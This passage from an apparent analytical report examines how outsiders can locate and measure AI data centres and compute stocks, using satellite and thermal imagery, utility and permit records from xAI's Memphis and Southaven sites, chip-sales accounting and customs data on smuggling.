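Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis, but argue that one study is enough to demonstrate that detection is possible at that scale. The study does show that software can recognise a large data centre in an image of one, but finding the same building in a search of a whole country is a different task. The test sample is also biased, and adding more sites would not fix this. Testers can only score the software on data centres whose locations and sizes are already public, and those are the ones that attracted attention or whose owners never tried to avoid it. A high score is therefore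 weak evidence that the software would find a site whose owner chose an unremarkable building, and almost no evidence that it would find one whose owner set out to deceive.

In a larger test published in September 2026, *Infra-Bench CLS*, Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues collected 18,756 satellite images of infrastructure on all seven continents. They used free images from the Sentinel satellites, in which each pixel covers 10 metres on a side. Each image shows a 600-metre square centred on a facility that OpenStreetMap lists as an airport, power plant, data centre or similar site. The researchers trained several AI models on about 70% of the images, tuned them on another 15% and tested them on the rest. The test images came from separate blocks of land 200 kilometres on a side, so a model could not do well just by having seen the same neighbourhood in training.

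The best model scored 77.6% on data centres, third among the ten kinds of facility in the results, after airports (85.3%) and railway stations (82.1%). The score, called F1, combines the share of real data centres the model recognised with the share of its "data centre" labels that were correct. If those two shares were equal, the model missed about 22 of every 100 data centres, and about 22 of every 100 of its "data centre" labels were wrong.

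That is impressive for images in which a whole cooling unit may fill only a pixel or two. The model, DINOv3, was first trained on 1.7 billion ordinary web images and needed only some further training on satellite images. When Guthrie and colleagues kept only 30% of those satellite training images, the model still scored an average of 52.5% across all ten kinds of facility, down from 57.9%. This suggests that the need for large numbers of training images, which the Federation of American Scientists had named as an obstacle to automatic detection, is a smaller obstacle than it seemed.

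The task was much easier than a search, though. Every image was centred on a piece of infrastructure, and the model only had to decide which kind. The choices didn't include warehouses, furniture factories or shopping centres, which are mostly what a searcher would see. The test also counted any data centre in OpenStreetMap, whether or not it held AI chips.

Researchers have run detectors over large areas for other purposes. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) presents a dataset of solar and wind installations derived from satellite images. It notes that false alarms increase with the amount of imagery a model is run on. To limit them, the researchers inspected the model's mistakes in different parts of the world, added them to its training data as counterexamples, and trained a second model to filter the first one's detections. A data-centre detector could be trained the same way, with warehouses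 and cold stores presumably the best counterexamples. Solar farms and wind turbines are easier to detect, however, because few other things look like them. In 2026, the Federation of American Scientists described automated detection of data centres as "primarily conceptual at present".

### Ten false alarms for every find

The difficulty is mostly arithmetic. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a country has a million large roofs and that 1,000 of them cover data centres. A program examines every roof. It catches all 1,000 data centres and wrongly flags just 1% of the other buildings. The share of its flags that are real is:

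(real sites × hit rate) ÷ (real sites × hit rate + other roofs × false-alarm rate)

The program wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 other roofs, or 9,990. It also flags the 1,000 data centres, so 9% of its 10,990 flags are correct. It raises about ten false alarms for each data centre it finds, even though it classifies 99% of buildings correctly.

These numbers are invented but not absurd. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by the researchers Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* used the 2024 edition of OpenStreetMap, which outlines more than 64 million buildings in the United States alone. Most of those are far too small to matter, but a program that checked all of them with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 640,000 false alarms.

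A single visual clue may wrongly flag more than 1% of ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a row of cooling towers beside a small building is suspicious, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. If the roofs in the example had towers at that rate, the clue alone would flag about 30,000 ordinary buildings. A row of towers is presumably rarer than a single tower, so the true number would be lower, but the 3% figure isn't enough to estimate how much lower.

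Flagged sites still need a closer look. SkyFi charges at least $40 for an existing image sharp enough to show generators and cooling towers, and at that price 10,990 images would cost about $440,000. At ten minutes per image, checking them would take one analyst some 1,800 hours, or roughly a year. A government or a well-funded institute could easily afford this. But the images may not show whether a site is a data centre, since some Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside and some warehouses and factories have plenty of equipment on their roofs.

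A tip-off is a much cheaper way to improve the results. If the million roofs were spread evenly over America's 3,000 or so counties, each county would have about 333. An analyst who learns from a newspaper that one county has a data centre can expect three false alarms and one real site there, and can check all four for $160. The program is no more accurate than before, but the tip-off has ruled out more than 99.9% of the buildings that could have caused false alarms, and the analyst now knows there is a site to find.

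A second kind of data, such as heat images or electricity connections, can do a similar job across the whole country. Suppose the analysts check every flagged site against it, and 90% of real data centres pass. The result depends heavily on how many of the false alarms also pass.

| Search (illustrative numbers) | Real sites flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
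| Images alone, 1% false alarms | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Images alone, 0.1% false alarms | 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| Images, then a second test that 1% of false alarms pass | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Images, then a second test that half of false alarms pass | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
| Images of one county after a tip-off | 1 | 3 | about 25% |

In the third row the two tests make unrelated mistakes, while in the fourth they are wrong about the same buildings. A cryptocurrency mine, for example, has rows of fans, gives off a lot of heat and draws heavy power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 such mines in the United States, with individual sites of up to 500 MW. A large mine would probably pass each of a cooling test, a heat test and a power test, and the agreement between them would look like strong evidence of an AI site.

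Another problem is that the table counts ordinary data centres as successes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centres' power went to non-AI work. The AI share has surely risen since, but an analyst looking for frontier training would still have to set aside many of the 1,000 correct finds.

The second test in the table also loses 100 real data centres. An analyst compiling a sample for investors would gladly accept that loss to get fewer false matches, but a treaty verifier could not, because the search must leave no large site unknown and each extra filter risks missing another. A treaty verifier would do better to keep the loose first test and inspect the doubtful sites. Baker and colleagues likewise expect images to help most in combination with inspections of suspect sites. Open-source analysts have no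 right to inspect sites, but they can use another source that Baker and colleagues list, public statements by companies that supply data centres with specialised equipment. These statements might reveal a site that its owner has not mentioned.

### A dispute that is mostly about known sites

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Heim and Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a building holds, what type they are, or how much power the building uses. The federation accepts that images cannot show chips or other indoor equipment, but says they are still valuable for independently checking visible equipment and construction progress, and for roughly estimating capacity.

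The two sides disagree more about power than about chips, and on power the record since 2024 favours the federation. At Colossus 2, estimates based on cooling equipment came within about 16% of figures the company later filed. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that images reveal little about power, as long as "power" means what a site could draw and not what it is drawing on a given day. On chips, Heim and Pilz still have the stronger case, because analysts have to rely on company statements or sales estimates to identify the chip type.

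The evidence so far concerns sites that analysts have already located. The Federation of American Scientists writes that images are not well suited to identifying data centres from scratch. One of its reasons is that recent images are harder to get than old ones. That is true of sharp images, but the free Sentinel satellites photograph the same places every few days, and the results of Guthrie and colleagues suggest that even these less detailed images contain a useful signal. Another is that little changes at a data centre once it is complete. That is a good reason to search while sites are under construction, when the cleared land is conspicuous, as it was in Madison County. This would not help analysts find a site in an existing building, such as the old factory that became Colossus.

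The most serious problem is that even very large data centres may look too generic to pick out. Analysts have found big installations by scanning images before, including missile silo fields in Chinese deserts in 2021. But little else in a desert looks like a silo field, while many buildings in an industrial district look like data centres. Clymer's result suggests that software can tell large data centres from at least some other buildings, but it doesn't show how often the software would mistake the rest for data centres.

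A tester could measure how well a detector finds unreported data centres by choosing a region with many data centres and good public records, such as central Ohio, and running the detector over every large building there without giving it any known locations. The tester could then check the results against permits and utility filings, counting the data centres the detector missed and the ordinary buildings it flagged. The result would hold only for places where data centres look like those in the test region. The same detector might do considerably worse in China, where substations are often indoors, and analysts would have much less evidence to find out because public records there are harder to check.

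## Power, heat and exhaust

When a program flags ten ordinary buildings for every data centre, analysts need other evidence to tell them apart, and electricity use is an obvious place to look. A site that uses hundreds of megawatts either draws power from a public grid, whose operators keep records, or burns fuel nearby, which produces exhaust and noise. Either way, nearly all the energy leaves the building as heat. Analysts can observe some of this from outside, though how much varies greatly by country.

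### What utilities and grid operators publish

Each large customer's meter readings would be the most useful record, but utilities generally do not publish them, so analysts have to rely on less direct data.

| Evidence | Who publishes it, and where | How often | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total electricity demand | The Energy Information Administration in the United States, the grid operators' association ENTSO-E in Europe, the National Energy Administration in China | Hourly in the United States, at least hourly in Europe, monthly in China | A grid area in the United States and Europe, a broad economic sector in China |
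| Expected demand from large new customers | American grid operators, such as ERCOT in Texas and PJM in the mid-Atlantic states | ERCOT several times a year, PJM yearly | Mostly totals, without customers' names |
| Supply to one site | Local utilities, chiefly publicly owned ones in the United States | When a board meets or the public asks | Megawatts at a named address |
| Gas turbines | State and county air regulators in the United States | When a company applies for a permit | Number and size of the machines |
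| Heat | Companies that operate thermal satellites and drones | To order; satellites can cover any country | One building or large piece of equipment |
| Exhaust | NASA and the European Space Agency, worldwide | About daily | An area several kilometres across |

Electricity demand totals for a whole grid area are too coarse to reveal one site. Memphis gets its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, whose peak demand is about 35,000 MW. The 300 MW that xAI requested for its first Memphis data centre, Colossus, is less than 1% of that, and a cold morning changes demand by far more. Ireland's statistics office publishes data centres' electricity use only as a national total.

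Figures on new customers seem better suited to finding sites, because a developer has to request power before using it. But they rarely give a name or address, and they include projects that nobody will build, so Cleanview had to compile its list of planned sites from other documents.

Board papers are more specific. TVA requires its board to approve any new customer above 100 MW, and the board approved xAI's first 150 MW at a public meeting in November 2024, five months after the local chamber of commerce announced the project. The vote therefore helped analysts measure the site, but they did not need it to find the site.

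### The substations at Colossus

The city-owned utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, disclosed more than most when it published a labeled Google Earth image of the Colossus site in July 2024. The labels marked an existing 8 MW substation to the north-east and the planned site of a 150 MW substation to the north-west. A satellite image from 19 October 2025 shows a third substation to the south-east, about as large as the second. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

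This matches the utility's announcement that xAI was receiving 150 MW, 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one. xAI had asked for 150 MW more, and the utility was building another substation to provide it by autumn 2025.

The federation counts this as a success for its inference, but the utility made the announcement in May 2025, five months before the image was taken. The case therefore shows that the two sources agree, but not that an analyst could have worked out the figure from the image alone. The inference also depended on comparison with a substation of known capacity next door, which few sites have.

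Even an analyst who read the substations perfectly would have underestimated the size of Colossus. According to the federation, the site has 200,000 chips. At about 1,400 watts each, the H100 figure that includes servers and networking, they would need some 280 MW before cooling, but the utility was supplying 150 MW in May 2025.

### Thirty-five turbines

Gas turbines made up the difference. Residents noticed them first, according to *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm that represents opponents of the turbines. In August 2024 the centre asked the Shelby County Health Department for any permits and learned that there were none. In January 2025 xAI applied to run 15 turbines. That spring the centre and SouthWings, a volunteer flying organisation, photographed the site from the air and counted 35 turbines.

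The mayor of Memphis replied that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. Ordinary photographs could not show how many were running, so the centre commissioned a second flight in late April with a thermal camera. Oil & Gas Watch's *Natural gas power grab for Musk AI data center in Memphis* reports that at least 33 were hot.

The centre put the turbines' combined capacity at 421 MW, or about 12 MW each. At full power, the 33 hot turbines would have produced nearly 400 MW on top of 150 MW from the grid, far more than the 300 MW published for the whole site. Either many turbines were running below capacity or the site was drawing more than the published figure. A thermal image cannot show which, but it does show that the mayor was wrong about how many turbines were on.

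In June 2025 the centre gave notice that it would sue xAI on behalf of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and xAI removed the turbines it had no permit for. The county approved 15 turbines in July. The federation says xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but the centre requested records that August and found no permits. The satellite image from October shows 12 turbines, so the federation concludes that xAI was within the permitted number.

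That conclusion is correct for the Memphis site, but xAI was already assembling a second set of turbines at a former power plant in nearby Southaven, Mississippi, to supply its next data centre, Colossus 2. The NAACP's complaint says they were installed between August and December 2025. The first public sign came in November, when neighbours complained about noise. An analyst checking only the known site would have recorded compliance while the company built a larger unpermitted plant in Southaven.

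### Whether temporary turbines need permits

The legal dispute matters for verification because a permit application creates a public record of the number and size of the turbines. If temporary turbines are exempt from permits, outsiders may learn of them only from a photograph or a noise complaint.

Shelby County maintained that temporary turbines did not need a permit. Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the Southaven turbines were also exempt, because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months. xAI's defence is that it relied on this advice. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rejected such exemptions in January 2026, writing that they "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all". Mississippi replied that the EPA's rule left permit decisions to the states.

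Nearly two weeks after the EPA's ruling, the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight flew a thermal drone over Southaven. Its article *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 of the 27 turbines there were running without permits. Floodlight also obtained public records showing that 18 of the 27 had run since November. The records are a useful check on the drone images because they come from a separate source, and 15 turbines running on one day is consistent with 18 running over three months.

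Regulators and courts have reached mixed decisions on the two sites:

- In December 2025 the local air pollution board dismissed an appeal against the Memphis permit as moot, meaning that there was no longer a live dispute to decide.
- In March 2026 Mississippi gave xAI a permit for a permanent plant of 41 turbines. The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* reports that the regulator upheld its own decision after two days of testimony.
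- In April the NAACP sued under the Clean Air Act, and in May it asked the court to shut the turbines down while the case continued.
- In June the US Justice Department tried to end the suit. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, describes its argument that cutting off power to Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security. The court refused on 19 October.
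- On 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports her finding that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources", and that Mississippi's advice to the company does not bind the court. Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, adds that the NAACP has the right to sue.

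The case can now go forward, but the court has not decided what penalty, if any, the company will pay.

Meanwhile, the number of turbines grew faster than outsiders could count them. The April complaint listed at least 27, with a capacity of 495 MW. In July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) took its count of 59 from regulators' emails. Gaffney reports 69 temporary turbines by July and a total capacity of about 1,775 MW.

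The average turbine in these counts therefore ranges from 12 MW in Memphis in 2025 to about 26 MW in Southaven in 2026, if the temporary turbines account for all the capacity there. An analyst who counts turbines in an image without identifying the model could misjudge capacity by a factor of two. The plant's capacity also exceeds what the data centre uses. Epoch AI's figure of 946 MW of IT power for Colossus 2 implies roughly 1,100 to 1,300 MW for the whole site, and the plant could generate at least a third more than the site uses. Some of the excess is presumably spare machines, and some may be for future growth.

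### What thermal satellites can add

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. Aeroplanes and drones carried the cameras used in Memphis and Southaven, and someone had to know where to send them. A satellite could take thermal images over any country. The British company SatVu launched one, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. *SatVu’s HotSat-2 Commercial Operations Begin* (Martin, 2026), a notice from one of the company's investors, reports that regular service had started by July.

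At that resolution, one of the 5.5-metre cooling-tower fans at Google's Omaha site would cover about two pixels in each direction, and the small fans on an air-cooled chiller could not be told apart. An analyst could probably tell which rows of equipment are warm, but estimating power would be much harder. Cooling towers release most of their heat as water vapour, so their temperature is a poor guide to how much heat they remove.

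SatVu claims that its images can show when a data centre starts operating. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), it promises investors proof "days or weeks" before a public announcement, "regardless of weather". The weather claim cannot be literally true of the images, because cloud blocks thermal infrared much as it blocks visible light. SatVu also had no working satellite when it published this in January 2026. Its first, HotSat-1, operated only from June to December 2023, according to the European Space Agency (ESA). The only site SatVu offered as an example was a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas.

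HotSat-2's first published images, in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), show two refineries and a gas plant but again no data centre. The satellite photographed one of the refineries, Hermanos Díaz in Cuba, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. This is encouraging, but a refinery's furnaces are much hotter than a data centre's chillers. Nobody appears to have tested the satellite on data centres whose start dates are known from other evidence, and the Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal imaging of data centres as future work.

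SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) gives the best published example for a data hall, a drone flight on 9 March 2026 over a site in Vineland, New Jersey, that belongs to the cloud company Nebius. Industry data listed two 50 MW units there as operational. The flight showed that the first had its cooling equipment in place but all of it was cold, and that the second was still a steel frame.

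SynMax sells this service, so its report is not an independent test, and a cold roof on one day does not prove that the computers had never run. The steel frame is harder to dispute, since servers cannot operate in a building without walls. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* provides some outside support for a delay. It reports that Nebius was struggling to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant in New Jersey, and that seven of Nebius's nine planned deliveries of computing capacity to Microsoft depend on that plant.

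Exhaust is weaker evidence than heat. The Southern Environmental Law Center cites a study, based on NASA data, that found 3% more nitrogen dioxide in the Memphis area after xAI arrived, with peaks in late 2024. Traffic, weather and other industry could easily cause a change that size. The result is consistent with earlier photographs, but a satellite that measures air over several square kilometres could not have identified the turbines. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* describes video of the plumes themselves. The video is much more specific evidence but, like the other Memphis images, it required someone to go there.

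### Data centres with their own power plants

xAI turned to turbines because the grid could not deliver power quickly enough, and other developers are doing the same. Cleanview counts four data centres, with a combined 2 gigawatts, that began generating their own power in an 18-month period. One of them, a Vantage site in Virginia, has run entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025, because the local utility could not connect it for years. Cleanview expects 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 gigawatts a year later.

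A site like Vantage's does not appear in the local utility's sales or in the regional grid's demand, so a search of grid data would miss it. It is easier to notice in other ways. Turbines have tall exhaust stacks, and they need a gas supply and usually an air permit. Neighbours a few hundred feet from the Vantage site compare the sound to jet engines. Moving off the grid therefore replaces data that analysts can search remotely with evidence that they can see or hear on site, which is more useful for confirming a suspected location than for finding one.

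The power plant may also be some distance from the computers. Colossus 2 is in Tennessee but gets electricity from gas burned in Mississippi, so an analyst has to connect two sites with separate state regulators to make sense of the figures.

Announcements of private power plants need checking too. Fermi America's website describes its Project Matador as under construction, but Cleanview found no noticeable activity in satellite images for months. Cleanview's explanation is that the company has no tenant and cannot raise the money to build without one. Cleanview also concluded from satellite images that an OpenAI site in New Mexico would probably miss its 2027 opening, after the state blocked the gas pipeline for the site's 2.45-gigawatt plant.

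### Other users of steady power

Utility records could help an analyst tell a data centre, whose demand is high and nearly constant, from most commercial buildings, which use much less power at night. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that many other customers have the same steady pattern, including metal smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and university campuses.

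Cryptocurrency mines are the facilities most easily confused with AI sites. An image of warm cooling equipment would look much the same whether the machines inside were mining bitcoin or training AI models, and SatVu uses a bitcoin mine to illustrate its data-centre service. The 137 American mines in the US Energy Information Administration's 2024 count have an estimated total of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. The total is half the facility power of all 99 data centres in Epoch AI's catalogue.

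An analyst can often resolve the confusion with other evidence. Smelters and paper mills are well-known plants with distinctive buildings. Cryptocurrency mines usually lack the rows of backup generators found at data centres, because an outage costs them only some income. But several American mining companies have converted sites to AI, so a site correctly identified as a mine two years ago may now hold AI chips that use the same grid connection.

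Training may have a more distinctive pattern of power use over very short periods. Thousands of chips finish each step together, every couple of seconds, and their power use can dip as they exchange results. A smelter's power use would not dip this way. Even the most frequent public figures are minutes apart and cover whole regions, so only someone with a meter on the site's power line could see the pattern.

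Smaller sites are harder to identify from their power use. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW. A utility would notice that load but could not tell from its size that it was for AI. A facility with 1,000 draws about 1 MW, and between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres worldwide are at least that large. One with 100 uses as much power as a mid-size commercial building, of which there are millions.

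### China and the Gulf

Almost every source in the Memphis case depended on local conditions. A city utility labelled its substations, lawyers could demand records from a county, and anyone could hire an aeroplane. The Federation of American Scientists describes China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as lower-transparency countries and therefore recommends satellite monitoring there.

China publishes monthly electricity use for the country and its main economic sectors, but these totals are too broad to reveal the use of a single campus. Cottier and Bye calculated 286 MW for Huawei's Horinger campus from its cooling equipment. They had no utility statement to check this against, such as the Memphis utility's statement that a named customer was receiving 150 MW.

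Gulf states mostly publish annual electricity totals for a whole country or emirate. At Khazna's site in Ajman, the utility's power station is next door but inside a white-roofed building. An analyst therefore cannot check the company's figure of 100 MW by comparing the station's transformers with those at a substation of known size.

Aerial photographs cannot replace satellite images, because a state can refuse to let anyone fly over, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. Analysts don't need a state's permission to use satellites, and can count turbines in Inner Mongolia as well as in Mississippi. With a clear thermal image of Horinger, they could test Cottier and Bye's judgement that its North zone holds no powerful AI chips by checking whether the roofs there are as warm as those in the South zone.

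## Chip sales, customs data and smuggling estimates

Analysts can use chip production and sales to estimate how much computing capacity exists and who bought most of it. Unlike power records and heat images, this method doesn't require them to have found the data centres first. It works because very few companies make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and that only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that AI chips need. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, also reports its revenue every quarter.

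### Counting chips and subtracting owners

In chip accounting, analysts estimate the total capacity of all the AI chips sold, subtract as much of it as they can attribute to named owners, and treat the remainder as the most that unnamed owners could hold.

Epoch AI calculates the total number of chips mainly from the revenue that chip sellers report and estimates of average prices. Tracing the owners is harder because Nvidia does not publish a list of customers. For Microsoft, Epoch AI starts from financial analysts' estimates that the company accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. Data-centre products made up about 88% of that revenue, and Epoch AI assumes that Microsoft buys nothing else from Nvidia, so it puts Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue at about 21%. The biggest customers also pay 5 to 10% less than others, so they get 3 to 6% more chips than their spending suggests.

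Epoch AI then compares the result with each company's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at 11% in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, the portion of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of the share to about 13%.

Some owners publish enough data to check the method. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, disclosed that it grew by 197,000 chips and 290 MW during 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip. Epoch AI's formula for satellite images gives 1,454 watts for an H100, including its share of the server and other equipment. The figures differ by about 1%, but the comparison relies on Epoch AI's assumption that CoreWeave was reporting IT power.

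The table shows the accounts at the end of 2025. The total and the three main parts are the Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. The breakdown by named owner comes from Epoch AI's estimates for each company.

| Owner | Capacity (million H100-equivalents) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | about 14.3 | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
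| All named owners | 15.7 | 78% |
| Chinese companies | 1.12 | 6% |
| Everyone else | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | 100% |

Koopmanschap and Barten give a total of 20.2 million "frontier AI chips", but that figure is almost certainly in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the 3.36 million in the "everyone else" row could be as few as 1.3 million chips if they were all B200s.

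Most of these chips probably have owners who are easy to find, including dozens of smaller AI cloud companies such as Nebius and Lambda. Projects backed by governments outside the United States supplied 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, and Tesla disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents that September. Epoch AI has not added up all these holdings, so a secret buyer could be among the owners, but nothing in the accounts suggests that there is one.

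Since 30 April 2026, Epoch AI has also listed chips smuggled into China as a separate category. It assumes that they did not come from the largest named customers, so it subtracts its median estimate of 660,000 from the remainder, leaving 2.7 million.

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock has kept the same pace, it grew from 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to roughly 40 million by the end of September 2026. Shipments of Google's own chips alone added 2 million in the third quarter. If the shares in the table have not changed, growth in the total stock has doubled the remainder to about 6.7 million, without anyone hiding chips.

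### Small errors, large remainders

A counting error can be a much larger share of the remainder than of the total. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected a mistake that had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, under Oracle's name and in the "other" category. The mistake had inflated the total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, an amount equal to about 30% of the 3.36 million remainder in the table.

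The effect of an error depends on where it is. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the chips that Google designs is wide, from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. But Epoch assigns all of these chips to Google, so an error in this estimate would change Google's holdings and the total by the same amount and would not change the remainder.

Errors in the estimates of Nvidia's customers do change the remainder. Other owners hold roughly a quarter of the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips, which implies an Nvidia total of about 13 million H100-equivalents. If Epoch AI has overstated the big cloud companies' share by five percentage points, unnamed owners have about 0.7 million more than the table shows, an increase of a fifth. In a worse case, where the world's total is 10% higher than Epoch AI estimates and unnamed buyers hold all the extra chips, the remainder would be 5.4 million, or 60% more than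 the table shows.

Nvidia counts a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and it can take months more to install the chips in a data centre. Some of the capacity in the table was therefore not yet installed. The table also leaves out the $21 billion of unsold or undelivered goods that Nvidia had at the end of 2025.

### What a customs record contains

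Sales figures show who paid for chips, while trade data can show where the chips went. Two kinds of trade data are available.

Governments publish monthly or annual trade totals by product type and trading partner, usually for free. These totals give value and often weight or quantity, but no company names. Shipment records are far more detailed. Good ones list each consignment's sender, receiver, product code, short description, weight and declared value. Firms such as ImportGenius and Panjiva collect these records from the countries that release them and sell access. Coverage is patchy. For example, the United States releases cargo lists for ships but not for aircraft, and AI servers are valuable enough to ship by air.

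Customs product codes were not designed to track AI chips. In *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, the trade-data website OEC uses code 854231 for processors, but the $304 billion of global imports under that code in 2023 included processors and controllers of every kind. World Trade Atlas warns in *AI compute supply chain* that such codes cannot separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs. American import codes are finer, and in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh (2026) used a language model to sort them by whether the goods help to build or run AI infrastructure. By this measure, AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025. That figure is useful to economists but doesn't help analysts find a particular cluster.

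Even broad trade totals can reveal a sudden change. Tom's Hardware reports in *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Lennart Heim, who is sceptical about satellite images, noticed the increase in official statistics. Malaysia was building many data centres at the time, but smugglers were also using it as a transit point, and the totals fit both explanations.

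Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can provide evidence of smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers would have had a reason to misdescribe the goods in Malaysia, where an accurate declaration might get them caught, but much less reason in China, which does not ban the chips. But some of the gap may come from legal trade. Countries often record imports by where the goods were made, so China could count a server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded it as an export to Singapore.

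Misdescribed goods are a serious problem for anyone searching shipment records. In June 2026 Malaysian customs seized 72 servers with AI chips at Kuala Lumpur airport that the sender had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a later seizure of servers declared as electric components. A search for "Nvidia" or for the customs code for servers would have missed both shipments.

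Analysts who search for named chips therefore find only a small part of the trade. *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), by the open-source investigation group AEOW/INPACT, identifies six shipments of Nvidia chips to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in all. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched more widely and found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. The October seizure in Malaysia alone was worth almost as much. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly.

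Export licences have the opposite weakness, because they can cover chips that are never shipped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports on American licences from December 2025 to May 2026, in records that mark the chips as "Approved, not shipped".

### Shreya and Megaspeed

Customs records are most useful when nobody has tried to falsify them. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that Shreya Life Sciences, a drug company in Mumbai, had sent 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August, for about $300 million. The reporters found the shipments in trade data that named the server model, which holds eight AI chips. That is about 8,900 chips at roughly $34,000 each including the server, a normal price for such chips, so the description and the declared value support each other.

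India had not joined the Western sanctions on Russia, so Shreya had little reason to hide what it was shipping. But Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025, and the senders of both seized consignments lied about the contents. Stricter rules can therefore make trade data less useful to outsiders, though they also give customs officers the power to inspect shipments.

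The Shreya records did not lead analysts to a data centre either, because the buyers were Russian trading companies that could have sent the servers anywhere. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* found Chinese resellers still offering restricted Nvidia chips to Russian customers in November 2026. An offer is weaker evidence than a shipment, since some sellers may not have the chips.

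The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows that import figures are more informative when someone also checks which chips are installed. According to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. That is about $34,000 per chip, which is a plausible price. But when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's data centres, it found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips.

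The missing 50,000 chips, 37% of the total, could be in China, but they could also have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. C4ADS adds that Megaspeed has a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China, which makes diversion more plausible but does not prove it. Epoch AI's model allows for anywhere from zero to 50,000 of the chips having reached China.

Outsiders could have worked out the 136,000 from trade data, but not the 86,000, which Nvidia's staff had to go inside the data centres to get. Satellite images might have helped a little. An estimate of the sites' power, accurate to within a factor of 1.4, could have hinted at a 37% shortfall but not established it.

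### Estimating the chips that nobody declared

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This covers chips taken into China in breach of American export controls, but not chips abroad that Chinese customers rent. Epoch AI combined two separate estimates, one of the chips leaving the legal market outside China and one of the chips on sale inside China.

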